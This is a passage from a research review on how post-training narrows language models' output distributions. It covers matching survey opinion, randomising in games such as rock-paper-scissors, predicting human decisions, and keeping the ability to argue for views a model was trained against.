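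On most questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on one option. Its answers resembled the most common view among liberals and moderates, not the range of views within either group. AI21's tuned model scored almost the same as its base model, though, at 0.804 against 0.810. OpenAI's smallest base model, ada, matched moderates best, at 0.822. The smallest model is unlikely to have learned the most about American opinion, so its score is probably partly due to spreading probability evenly across the options.

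Sorensen and colleagues compared more pairs of models, using 741 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of cross-national surveys, and 120 questions from a personality test. They averaged over five prompts containing example questions with randomly chosen answers, to avoid steering the models towards any particular answer letter.

To control for flatness, they also shuffled each model's probabilities among the options at random, which keeps the entropy the same but removes any information about which answers are popular. The table shows how far the distributions are from Americans' answers to the GlobalOpinionQA questions.

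| Base → tuned | Tuning | Distance | Distance after shuffling | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA → Alpaca | SFT | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.45 → 0.50 | 1.38 → 1.15 |
| LLaMA → Tulu | SFT | 0.38 → 0.52 | 0.45 → 0.62 | 1.38 → 0.67 |
| Llama 2 7B → Chat | SFT and RLHF | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.51 → 0.66 | 1.20 → 0.61 |
| Llama 2 13B → Chat | SFT and RLHF | 0.37 → 0.53 | 0.51 → 0.67 | 1.19 → 0.51 |
| Gemma 7B → IT | SFT and RLHF | 0.36 → 0.52 | 0.45 → 0.61 | 1.40 → 0.81 |

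In five pairs, the base model was closer to the public. A sixth pair, from OpenAI, showed almost no difference here, and its tuned model was closer on the personality test, but it isn't clear how the two models are related. The Americans' answers had an entropy of 0.99. The base models spread their probability more widely than that, and all the tuned models except Alpaca spread it more narrowly.

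After shuffling, the base models were still closer to people than the tuned models were, by about the same margin (0.16 both before and after for Llama 2 13B). Sorensen and colleagues conclude that entropy explains some of the similarity to people and that knowledge of the answers may explain some too. Their figures also suggest that the tuned models hadn't lost that knowledge. Shuffling added 0.14 to the distance of both Llama 2 13B models and 0.09 to that of both Gemma models, so having the probabilities on the right options helped the tuned models as much as the base models. These distances aren't strictly additive, so this comparison can't exactly separate the effect of knowledge from that of entropy.

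The table doesn't isolate preference training either. Tulu's entropy fell by half with SFT alone.

### When the answer is "both"

A survey forces the model to choose one option, but a chatbot can describe several views in one reply. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, tested whether tuned models do this. They put 434 contested questions to the base and Chat versions of Llama 2 7B, drew five replies per question, and had GPT-4 label each reply "yes", "no", "both" or "other".

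Most of the base model's replies took one side, while most of the Chat model's answered "both". The Chat model's five replies to a question were also much more likely to share a label, and their average word overlap was 0.36, up from 0.17 for the base model. They were about eleven times as long, so each had room for views that the base model gave only across several samples.

A tuned model that always presents both sides of a question still expresses disagreement, but within each reply instead of between replies. If a base model answers "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%, its stances have 0.97 bits of entropy. The tuned model's stances have none, so a measure of answer spread registers a collapse, even though someone who asks once gets both sides from the tuned model and only one from the base model.

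Lake and colleagues also checked whether tuning had removed useful content. On 50 open-ended questions, GPT-4 rated how helpful each base-model reply was and whether the Chat model's reply covered the same information. Where the Chat model left something out, the base model's reply was usually unhelpful. They conclude that tuning mostly filters and combines what the base model already produces. Giving the base model a few example answers, without further training, also made its stances more consistent, which fits that explanation.

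An answer of "both", however, doesn't show whether the public splits 60/40 or 95/5, whereas repeated samples from a well-matched model would. It can also create a false balance. One of the contested questions is whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and a reply that treats the two answers as equally reasonable is worse than a plain "no". Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a model could state how much support each view has, but note that current models struggled to do this.

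The study tested one small model with all its tuning stages combined, so it doesn't show whether RLHF or SFT taught the model to say "both". It does show that the multiple-choice surveys can make a model look more one-sided than it is in use. A model that would explain both sides in conversation has to put its probability on a single letter in the survey.

### Opinion spread in newer models

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) tested the base version of Llama 3.1 70B and the three training stages of Tulu 3 built on it. Each prompt described a real respondent to the World Values Survey in about 60 words, and the model predicted that person's answer. The test covered 10,000 predictions across six questions and twelve countries. Ziaei measured spread as the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the real answers, so a value of 1 means the predictions varied as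 much as the real answers.

| Stage | Exactly right | Spread, all countries | Five rich Western countries | Seven other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| SFT | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| DPO | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| RLVR | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) removed half the spread of opinion in this line of models, and far more outside the West. DPO restored a little of that spread, so preference training did not cause the narrowing here. SFT also did most of the narrowing in the Think line of Olmo 3.

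A good predictor should show some narrowing, because Ziaei took the model's single most probable answer for each person, and 60 words can't settle what someone thinks. Ziaei estimates that even the best possible predictor would show only about 0.31 of the human spread. The narrowing counts against the SFT model because it lost half its spread but was right only 0.9 points more often. The base model's predictions also matched the real distributions more closely than those of any other model in the study, with an average Wasserstein distance of 0.52, compared with 0.71 after SFT.

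*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a broader comparison, found that the effect of tuning depends on how divided people are. It tested 13 pairs of base and tuned models on 20 datasets of survey answers, moral dilemmas and other choices. A score of 100 means a model's predictions match the distribution of human answers perfectly, and 0 means they are on average no better than an even split across the options. Tuning added up to 40 points on questions where most people agreed. The gain shrank as disagreement grew, and tuning lowered scores once the entropy of people's answers passed about 80% of its maximum.

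The test's design partly explains this pattern. When people divide almost evenly, a base model that gives every answer a similar probability scores well, even if those probabilities reflect nothing about the question. Hu and colleagues also read the base models' distributions from token probabilities but had the tuned models write theirs as percentages. Each method suits its kind of model, but the comparison then mixes the effect of tuning with the effect of using a different method.

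The method matters because a model can describe a distribution better than it samples from it, as in the earlier example of a biased coin. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) calls this the "knowledge-to-simulation gap". In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) measured the gap in six tuned models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on three sets of opinion questions. Entropy, as a share of its maximum, was 0.75 for people, 0.32 for the models' token probabilities and 0.85 for the percentages the models wrote. So the models sampled too narrowly but described opinion as slightly more divided than it was.

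Liu and colleagues compared the two distributions in three of these models on the World Values Survey. The top answers in both were about equally close to the public's most common answer, so the stated percentages were better mainly in shape, which fits the result of the shuffling control. But the two distributions had different top answers on 37% of questions, so a good stated distribution doesn't show which answer the model will give when asked to pick one.

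Flat distributions also distort the results when models state percentages. With no country named in the prompt, Olmo 3.1 32B's percentages matched Mongolia second best among 66 countries and regions, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Mongolian opinion being spread almost evenly over the options. High scores for recent models call for caution for the same reason. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), GPT-5 had the highest average alignment with the World Values Survey, at 0.862, but an even split across the options can score 0.90 on a question with moderately divided answers.

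### Can a higher temperature restore the spread?

A higher temperature repaired the calibration of some tuned models. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, tried the same remedy on opinions, using the Pew questions and a small tuned model, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. The average Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and Americans' answers was 0.22. The best single temperature for all questions reduced it to 0.17. Choosing the best temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11, the lowest that changing temperature alone can achieve, but this requires knowing the survey results in advance.

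Raising the temperature helps larger models by a similar amount. Liu and colleagues' results imply that, averaged over Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4.1, the total variation distance from Americans' answers falls from 0.61 at a temperature of 0 to 0.47 at a temperature of 2. The distance was smaller when the study's six models wrote percentages, averaging 0.29 over all three sets of questions.

Ziaei reports that raising the temperature didn't restore the spread at all. The test used models that Ziaei had trained further with DPO on survey answers, and it stopped at a temperature of 1, where a model samples from its unaltered probabilities. Going from 0 to 1 changed only 3.7% of the larger model's predictions and raised its spread from 0.50 to 0.51. This shows that the model's own probabilities had become very concentrated, but the test leaves open whether a temperature of 2 or 3 would restore the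 spread.

Raising the sampling temperature can make a model match human opinion less closely when people mostly agree. In *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions*, Pavlovic and Poesio (2024) had GPT-3.5 judge whether messages in three datasets were offensive or abusive, and compared ten samples per message with the votes of several annotators. Raising the temperature from about 0 to 2 reduced the total variation distance between the model's answers and the annotators' votes from 0.26 to 0.22 on the dataset with the most disagreement, but increased it from 0.08 to 0.10 on the one with the least. Unlike with the newer models, asking GPT-3.5 to write percentages did worse than sampling on all three datasets, mainly because it reported disagreement where the annotators had none.

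Varying the prompt may reproduce the spread of human answers better than varying the temperature. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) tested three tuned models on a questionnaire with five options per item. When the prompt did not describe a respondent, the models' answers had an entropy of 1.24 bits, compared with 2.20 for real people's answers. Adding a respondent's results on another questionnaire to the prompt raised the entropy to 2.01 bits, and no change of temperature came close. A description gives the model some of the reasons people differ, whereas a higher temperature only adds randomness.

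### Should an assistant mirror the public?

Some uses require a model to reflect how human opinion is divided. A researcher who pilots a survey on a model wants it to reproduce real disagreement, and a model that gives every simulated Nigerian the same opinion is useless for that. Sorensen and colleagues argue more broadly that developers should often try to increase pluralism, because many societies value it and because exposure to different ideas improves deliberation.

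Santurkar and colleagues are more cautious, and offer their scores as a way to notice whose views a model leaves out, not as a target to optimize. A model that matched a population perfectly would also reproduce its prejudices, and no single distribution can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion. Sorensen and colleagues accept much of this, acknowledging that a general assistant has no obvious reference population and that random variation is undesirable in settings such as customer support.

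Mirroring also does little for the individual user. Suppose 60% of the public thinks the voting age should be 16 and 40% disagrees. If 1,000 people ask a model that mirrors opinion perfectly, it tells 600 of them yes and 400 no. The totals are right, but nobody learns that the public is divided. A model that gives all 1,000 the main arguments and the 60/40 figure informs each of them better, even though its answers don't vary.

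That 60/40 figure is a factual claim that can be checked with a survey, so a model can be accurate about public opinion without holding or sampling the public's opinions. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of vaccination, where attitudes vary between populations even when the medical evidence is clear. A model should follow the evidence when asked whether a vaccine works, but report how opinion is divided when asked what people in a given country think of it.

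One item in Ziaei's test asks whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. The survey-trained Tulu model predicted 1 for all 1,544 respondents, and GPT-4o's predictions had no spread either, although the average answer in Kenya was 3.44. Most developers would want an assistant to answer 1 every time when asked for its own view, but that answer is wrong as a prediction of what Kenyans told the survey. When Ziaei had GPT-4o state a distribution and then sampled from it, the spread returned, though accuracy fell by 12 points.

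Opinion shares also mean something different from calibrated confidence. A model may split 50/50 on a question because it has learned that people are evenly divided, or because it has no information about what they think. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) makes the same distinction between human disagreement, which comes from differences in perception and culture, and the spread that temperature produces in a model's samples. Better evidence about the cause of a patient's cough should move a model's probability towards one diagnosis, but better evidence about a divided public should leave its distribution of opinions divided.

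Training a model to match the spread of human opinion can make it worse at questions with one right answer. When Jo fine-tuned the small Llama model on survey shares, its distance from Americans' answers to new questions fell from 0.22 to 0.13, which was about as good a result as choosing the best temperature for each question. But on MMLU, a test made up of questions with one right answer, the tuned model spread its probability more widely than before and got fewer answers right in nearly all of the 15 subjects that Jo plotted.

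## Do tuned models keep more than one strategy in play?

Survey answers should vary because people disagree, while moves in many games should vary because an opponent can exploit a predictable player. Tuned models are usually more predictable than their base models in such games, and worse at predicting what people do in games that last several rounds. But much of the base models' advantage comes from spreading probability evenly, which makes a model unpredictable without requiring any understanding of the game.

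### Mixed strategies

A player using a pure strategy always makes the same move in the same situation, while a player using a mixed strategy picks moves at random, with a set probability for each. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. The only equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors is for both players to pick each move with probability one third.

Suppose a player in rock-paper-scissors chooses rock 50% of the time and paper and scissors 25% each. An opponent who knows this can play paper every time, winning half the rounds and losing a quarter, for a net score (wins minus losses) of 25 per 100 rounds. A player who chooses each move a third of the time averages zero against any opponent, so they can't be exploited in this way, but they also can't profit from an opponent who plays too much rock.

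Playing well therefore takes three abilities: choosing the right mix, carrying it out unpredictably, and predicting what other players will do. A player can have one without the others. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) tested tuned models on matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. The larger models made each choice about half the time, which is the right mix, but they did it predictably, by alternating. In some runs, one player won every round.

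### Random integers and the number 7

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) provides the main comparison of base and tuned models. It compares Llama 3.1, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with four tuned versions of each size. Three are Tulu 3 models, taken after SFT, after DPO and after the final reinforcement learning stage. The fourth is Meta's own Llama-Instruct, trained with SFT, DPO and rejection sampling, which keeps only the best of several sampled responses for further training.

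West and Potts asked each model for a random integer from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers. The base models came much closer than the tuned ones to choosing all eleven numbers equally often. Llama-Instruct answered 7 most of the time. That was also the base models' most common answer, and people favour it too when asked for a random number, so tuning seems to have exaggerated an existing bias. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) found a change in the same direction in all 15 of its usable pairs of base and tuned models.

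West and Potts raised the temperature for the smaller tuned models until their next-token entropy was at least as high as the base model's, but the numbers the models generated were still less evenly distributed than the base model's. Much of the extra probability seems to have gone to tokens that weren't valid answers.

When the models wrote ten numbers in a row, they used the numbers much more evenly overall. The final 70B Tulu model used the eleven numbers more evenly than its base model did. But the tuned models most often wrote sequences with no repeats, which a random source would produce about once in 650 tries. The base models' sequences most often had three repeats, as random ones do.

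### Playing against an opponent that knows the odds

West and Potts then had the models play ten-round games against a program that read their probabilities before each move. In rock-paper-scissors, the program played whatever beat the model's most likely move. In hide and seek, the model chose one of seven hiding places and the program searched the most likely one. A random player would have a net score of 0 in rock-paper-scissors and about 71 in hide and seek, where it would be caught one time in seven.

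| Game and size | Base | Tulu, SFT | Tulu, DPO | Tulu, final | Llama-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | −21.6 | −25.4 | −34.9 | −40.1 | −36.9 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | −15.0 | −21.3 | −34.0 | −33.6 | −50.1 |
| Hide and seek, 8B | +33.8 | −18.2 | −50.0 | −55.2 | −13.0 |
| Hide and seek, 70B | +51.0 | +6.2 | −30.2 | −33.6 | −38.0 |

The base model did best in all four tests, and the SFT model came second in three. In rock-paper-scissors, SFT lowered the Tulu models' scores by 4 to 6 points, and DPO lowered them by another 10 to 13. In hide and seek, SFT lowered scores by 45 to 52 points and DPO by another 32 to 36. So preference training made these models more predictable, but in hide and seek SFT had the larger effect. SFT's share of the drop is less certain, because the tuned models used a chat template and the base model didn't.

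In rock-paper-scissors, the base models usually gave their most likely move a probability of around 50%. In some rounds, the 70B Llama-Instruct gave its most likely move a probability close to 100%. All the tuned models were more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss.

An ordinary opponent can't read a model's probabilities, so these scores measure how concentrated the probabilities are, not how well the model would do against a person. They also don't show that the base models understood the games. A model that knew nothing about hide and seek could get a perfect score by giving all seven places equal probability, just as a model that knew nothing about public opinion can score well on a survey where opinion is divided.

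### Can base models follow an uneven mix?

Testing a model on an uneven distribution shows whether it can match the target or only spreads its answers evenly. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told three pairs of base and tuned models, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, to draw from five stated distributions, and sampled 200 answers for each. The table gives the total variation distance from the target, where 0 is a perfect match, and the distance a model would get by giving every option the same probability. The averages also include two even targets, a fair coin and the numbers 1 to 5.

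| Target | Even split | Three base models | Three tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | 0.20 | 0.03 to 0.15 | 0.02 to 0.30 |
| 40/10/0/10/40 | 0.40 | 0.30 to 0.37 | 0.35 to 0.73 |
| 50/20/10/10/10 | 0.30 | 0.30 to 0.36 | 0.45 to 0.50 |
| Average of all five | 0.18 | 0.19 to 0.20 | 0.34 to 0.54 |

The base models came closer to the 70/30 target than an even split would have. On the last uneven target they did no better than an even split, and on average they did slightly worse. So they can carry out a stated mix only to a limited extent. The tuned models did worse on average than the base models in all three families, although the tuned Llama model was nearly perfect at 70/30, where its base model was off by 0.15.

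Jang and colleagues also followed OLMo 2 through its training stages. The average distance rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. SFT and DPO each added about 0.09. Preference training isn't necessary for the effect. The tuned Mistral model was also much worse than its base, and it had no RLHF stage, according to public descriptions.

Prompt format doesn't explain the loss either. Jang and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and gradually added the weight changes from OLMo 2's SFT stage to the base model. The distance rose from 0.236 for the base model to 0.317 with the full changes, and to 0.410 with 1.25 times the changes.

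### Choosing a mix and carrying it out

The most recent models have the same problem. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested six of them: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. One task tested only whether a model could carry out a given mix. The prompt told it to choose one letter with a stated probability between 1% and 99% and another letter the rest of the time.

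None of the six models reliably matched the stated probabilities. When they reasoned first, their choices were off by 15.5 to 18.7 percentage points on average. A model that always picked the likelier letter, and split evenly when the two were equally likely, would be off by 15.4 points on average. Claude Haiku and Gemini did always pick the likelier letter when the probabilities were unequal. Reasoning made some models worse, including Qwen3.8, whose average error was 9.1 points when it answered immediately and 18.4 when it reasoned.

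When the models could see their earlier choices, they produced patterns instead of random draws. With a 50/50 target, all 48 of Gemma's ten-choice sequences contained exactly five of each letter. Random draws would produce about 12 such sequences.

Foster then gave the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. A model can use it to choose the first letter 30% of the time by picking that letter whenever the number is below 0.3. With the tool, the average error fell to between 0.9 and 3.0 points, about what sampling noise alone would produce.

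To test whether the models also choose the right mix, Foster used matching pennies with unequal prizes. In one version, the first player chooses Top or Bottom and the second chooses Left or Right. The first player earns $80 for Top and Left, $20 for Bottom and Right, and $10 otherwise. The second player earns $20 when the first earns $10, and $10 otherwise.

A first player who always chose Top for its $80 prize would meet Right every time and earn $10. In equilibrium, each player's mix of choices depends on the other's prizes. The first player chooses Top half the time, so that the second player gains nothing by favouring Left or Right. The second player chooses Left one time in eight, so that Top and Bottom both earn the first player $18.75 on average.

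Without the tool, each of the six models chose Top between 95% and 99.7% of the time in games with this ratio of prizes, averaged over different base prizes. People chose it 96% of the time in an earlier experiment. Many of the models had still worked out the right mix. In the random sample of 68 replies that Foster read, all 16 from Gemma and all 12 from Qwen calculated the equilibrium and then argued for a single action.

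That isn't necessarily a mistake in a single game. At equilibrium both actions earn the same on average, so a player loses nothing by picking one as long as the opponent can't guess which. The prompt described a one-time decision and didn't tell the models to randomise. But thousands of users may rely on the same model, and an opponent who has faced one copy can predict the others.

Access to the random-number tool didn't fully solve this, because the models didn't always use it. Gemma used it in 98% of decisions when the prizes were symmetric but only 7% when they weren't. Against four of the six models, an opponent who had studied their earlier choices could still earn an estimated 4% to 14% more than at equilibrium. The exceptions were Claude Haiku and GPT-6 Luna, which used the tool in most decisions. Foster tested no base models, so these results can't show that preference training,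 or any other tuning, caused the failures.

*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) also separated the decision to randomise from the ability to do it. Two players each had seven horses of different speeds and raced them one pair at a time. The best strategy against a strong opponent was to pick the next horse at random. The software suggested a random horse before every race, so a model only had to accept it. Of the five tuned models, the stronger ones accepted the suggestion more often when the prompt said that random play was the equilibrium, while the weaker ones kept to their own plans. Against weak opponents, the stronger models sensibly stopped randomising and exploited their opponents' habits. This experiment had no base models either.

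Tuned models can also produce their own randomness if a prompt tells them how. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) told models to write a random string, then calculate their choice from it, for example by adding the characters' numerical codes and taking the remainder after division by three. This works because small amounts of randomness add up over many characters. For example, if a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the number of heads in five flips is odd 50.5% of the time.

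With this method, DeepSeek-R1 chose rock, paper and scissors almost as evenly as a computer's random-number generator did. Its average score against ten strong rock-paper-scissors programs was also close to zero, whereas it lost when the prompt only told it to choose randomly. So tuning had not removed all the randomness from the model's output, but the model didn't use it well when it answered directly.

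### Predicting what people will do

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of base and tuned models on how well they predicted 10,050 decisions people made in multi-round games. The people bargained over how to split money, decided whether to trust a seller, negotiated prices, and played repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers gave each model the rules and the history so far, read its probabilities for the possible next moves, such as "accept" and "reject", and correlated them with what people did. The model with the higher correlation counted as the better predictor.

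The study excluded model pairs if either model put, on average, less than 80% of its probability on the possible moves, or if both predicted poorly. It also tested one-shot (single-round) games and choices between lotteries.

| Decisions | Base model won | Tuned model won |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
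| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons in multi-round games, while tuned models won 4.1 to 1 in one-shot games and 2.2 to 1 on lotteries. In the multi-round games, among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the base model's correlation was typically higher by 0.36 in bargaining and 0.43 in negotiation, but by only 0.11 in repeated matrix games.

The tuned models used chat templates and the base models didn't, so Shapira and colleagues repeated the test with matching prompts. Base models still won, by 5.0 to 1 when both had plain text and 5.3 to 1 when both had the tuned model's template, compared with 9.7 to 1 in the original test. The difference in format may explain some of the original margin, but it doesn't explain why base models won.

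Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning shifts a model's predictions towards how people ought to play. In one-shot games, people's choices correlated fairly well with equilibrium (0.62), and the tuned models' predictions correlated with it more than the base models' did (0.41 against 0.28). In longer games, people retaliate, build reputations and respond to how the other player treated them. Tuned models also did better than base models in the first round of the bargaining games, by 61 wins to 32, but lost 82 to 4 from the second round on. Their first-round leads in negotiation and persuasion were small and could be due to chance.

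The pattern is strong evidence that tuned models don't simply predict everything worse. The explanation is less certain, partly because "how people ought to play" can mean two things. Under game theory, the right move in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is to betray the other player, but a human rater would probably approve of cooperating. Three of the four tuned models that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested cooperated in every round of a repeated version when they answered without reasoning, even though they were told in the prompt that mutual betrayal was the equilibrium. Another possible explanation is that the tuned models are just worse at using a long history.

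Sharper probabilities could also have lowered the tuned models' correlations, because pushing probabilities towards 0% and 100% hides differences between situations. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) is evidence that sharpening isn't the whole explanation. It tested Qwen3, Olmo 3 and Llama 3 models on human responses from psychology experiments, and the base models were also better at picking the option a person chose. Sharpening alone wouldn't change which option a model ranks first. The tuned models did worse whatever the training objective, which suggests that preference training isn't the only cause.

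*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tested whether models can predict an opponent during play, rather than people from transcripts, using programmed opponents whose true move probabilities the researchers knew. SFT on good moves improved an already tuned Qwen model's play against one opponent, but the model predicted opponents' moves less accurately than if it had always said 50% (a mean squared error of 0.131, compared with 0.052). When the prompt described the opponent's type, another copy trained directly on the opponents' probabilities had an error of 0.010, less than a fifth of what always saying 50% would have scored on that test.

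### Does predictable play mean lost uncertainty?

The comparisons with base models show that tuning makes models worse at playing unpredictably and at predicting people in multi-round games. They don't test whether tuning makes models worse at choosing the right mix of strategies, and Foster's replies show that tuned models can often calculate that mix.

Predictable play alone is weak evidence about a model's uncertainty. A rock-paper-scissors player who has no idea which move is best might play rock every time. Better information should narrow a diagnosis, but a player who understands the game perfectly still plays each move a third of the time to keep the opponent uncertain, and can be sure that this is the right strategy.

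A model can also represent a mix of strategies accurately but fail to play it, so its choices are a poor guide to what it has learned. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to draw from stated distributions, its average distance from the target was 0.52. When they asked it to write out the probabilities instead, the distance was only 0.03.

The results from Shapira and colleagues are more directly relevant to a player's uncertainty about what the opponent will do, but they measured correlation, not calibration. Xie and colleagues scored forecasts in a way that penalises wrong probabilities. Running their test on base models as well would show whether tuning damages this kind of uncertainty.

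## Can a tuned model still represent a view or hypothesis it does not favour?

A model can work out the right mix of moves in a game and still always play the same one. In the same way, a tuned model that always answers "asthma" may still represent whooping cough, the diagnosis with a 10% chance in the cough example. It could do this in four ways:

- **sampling** it, so that about 10% of its replies say whooping cough
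- **stating** that whooping cough has a 10% chance
- **including** it in a list of possible causes
- **arguing** for it faithfully when asked, with the evidence that a doctor who suspected it would use

Only sampling a diagnosis and stating its probability can amount to calibration. If a model gives whooping cough in 10% of its samples, or states a 10% chance, it is calibrated only if whooping cough turns out to be the cause in about 10% of such cases. If a model merely lists whooping cough as a possibility for 200 patients, the lists would look the same whether 20 of them had it or two, and a doctor deciding whether to order a test needs to know the difference. Arguing for a diagnosis doesn't involve a probability either, since a model can make a good case for one with a 10% chance or a 0.1% chance.

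Many calibration scores change little when a model loses a minority hypothesis. An ECE computed on the top answer leaves out the probabilities of all other answers. If a model gives whooping cough 0.1% instead of the correct 10%, its expected Brier score on that diagnosis rises only from 0.09 to 0.10, but its expected log loss roughly doubles, from 0.47 to 1.00 bits.

### Training a model towards one side

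Dierking and colleagues tested whether training a model to favour one view damages its ability to take up the opposite one. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each question has two reasonable answers, which express opposite poles of one of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism. One question asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open, a choice that reflects how comfortable someone is with uncertainty.

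For each dimension, the researchers trained a separate copy of a model towards each pole, so each setup had twelve runs. They kept all the questions about work and family, and a third of the rest, for testing. They used SFT on Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and GPT-4.1 mini, RLHF on Llama 3.1, and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4.1 mini was already a finished assistant, so its runs show the effect of further training, not of turning a base model into an assistant.

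A model's default is the answer it prefers when the prompt doesn't mention a view. To measure steerability, the researchers described one of two opposing views and told the model to answer accordingly, then did the same for the other view. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed both instructions. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 after SFT, and after a repair that trained the model to recognise which answer expresses which view.

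| Share of test questions | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions for both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises the answers for both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

(The 50% is an average over runs in opposite directions, so it doesn't mean that the model started out neutral on each question.)

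Steerability fell to 27% after only 48 training steps. It also fell on topics that were not in the training data. On questions about work and family, the final models followed both instructions only about 1% of the time. The models had therefore learned something more general than the answers to particular questions.

With DPO, a strong default and steerability came apart. GPT-4.1 mini favoured the trained side almost every time at every penalty strength the researchers tried, as one would expect from DPO when every label favours the same side. But steerability stayed above 80% when β was 2 and fell below 25% when it was 0.05, a value within the typical range that Slocum and colleagues report. (As before, a smaller β means a weaker penalty.)

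RLHF moved the default more gradually. The trained side was the default on 52% of questions at a β of 0.2, 69% at 0.05 and 90% at 0.02. Steerability declined during training at every β, and faster when the penalty was weaker. These multiple-choice figures are less reliable than those for DPO, because after RLHF the models put an average of at most 41% of their probability on the two answer letters.

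The RLHF experiments also show how a minority view can disappear before anyone trains the language model. To imitate disagreement among raters, the researchers reversed the preference on a random 25% of the training questions. The reward models still preferred the majority's side on at least 83% of new questions in every dimension. With the weakest penalty, the language model's default was about as one-sided as with unanimous labels (93% and 92%). When the researchers reversed 45% of the preferences, the figure was still 70%.

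### Can't or won't?

A model that does not follow an instruction to answer as a collectivist may be unable to identify the answer a collectivist would choose, or it may be able to identify that answer but still choose the other. To separate these cases, Dierking and colleagues gave the model the same question and description of a view, but asked which answer expressed that view. They counted a question as recognised only if the model was right for both opposing views. A failure to follow an instruction is a "won't" failure if the model recognised both answers, and a "can't" failure if it also failed the recognition task.

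Most failures were of the second kind, so the researchers attribute most of the lost steerability to lost recognition. The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears, because a model that picks the answer from its trained side whatever the prompt asks would fail the recognition test even if it could still tell the two views apart. Passing requires two correct choices, so a model that guessed at random would pass 25% of the time. Llama passed only 11% of the time after SFT, which suggests that it often picked the answer from its trained side.

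The models' free-text answers also suggest that training weakened their ability to argue for the other view without removing it. The researchers removed the answer options, told Llama to argue for the side it had been trained against, and had another language model rate the replies from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the requested side. The average fell from 6.28 before training to 5.12 afterwards. Late in training, one set of checkpoints followed both multiple-choice instructions on only 0.7% of questions, but their free-text answers still leaned towards the requested side (4.89).

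Steering also does not always depend on passing the recognition test. Before training, Llama followed both instructions on 88% of questions but recognised both answers on only 76%, so on at least 12% of all questions it followed both instructions despite failing the test. The mismatch was larger in a replication with Pew survey questions, where the two sides were the majority positions of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans. In that replication, one-sided SFT lowered steerability from 46% to 31%, while recognition rose from 13% to 33%.

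Further training on recognition questions alone restored steerability to 95% in the Llama models that had lost almost all of it. Steerability also recovered on unfamiliar topics, but rose only to 66% on the political survey questions. Most of the models kept their trained default, although adherence to it fell to 35% in one of the twelve runs.

Recovery took few training steps, which suggests that SFT had made the opposing view hard to reach rather than erasing it. The recovery doesn't prove that losing recognition caused the loss of steerability. The researchers note that the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so the repair may partly have taught the models to attend to descriptions of a view in that format.

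Dierking and colleagues also caution that their setup isn't meant to represent deployed models, whose training usually combines many objectives and values. Their experiments show what one-sided training can do, but not how much steerability ordinary assistants have lost.

### Predicting a person from a few examples

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) measures the loss in published models and proposes a training method of the same name as a remedy. Its tests, called Spectrum Suite, draw on more than 40 data sources. Many of the tasks show a model several answers from one person, such as survey responses, and ask it to predict that person's next answer. If the person holds unusual views, the model has to give the examples more weight than its own expectations.

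The researchers compared base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tried three prompt formats for each tuned model and kept the best result, so an unsuitable format is unlikely to explain poor scores. Tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons, made no significant difference in 33 and raised it in 7. (The published counts leave out one comparison.) Two of the gains were in predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, a task close to what preference training teaches.

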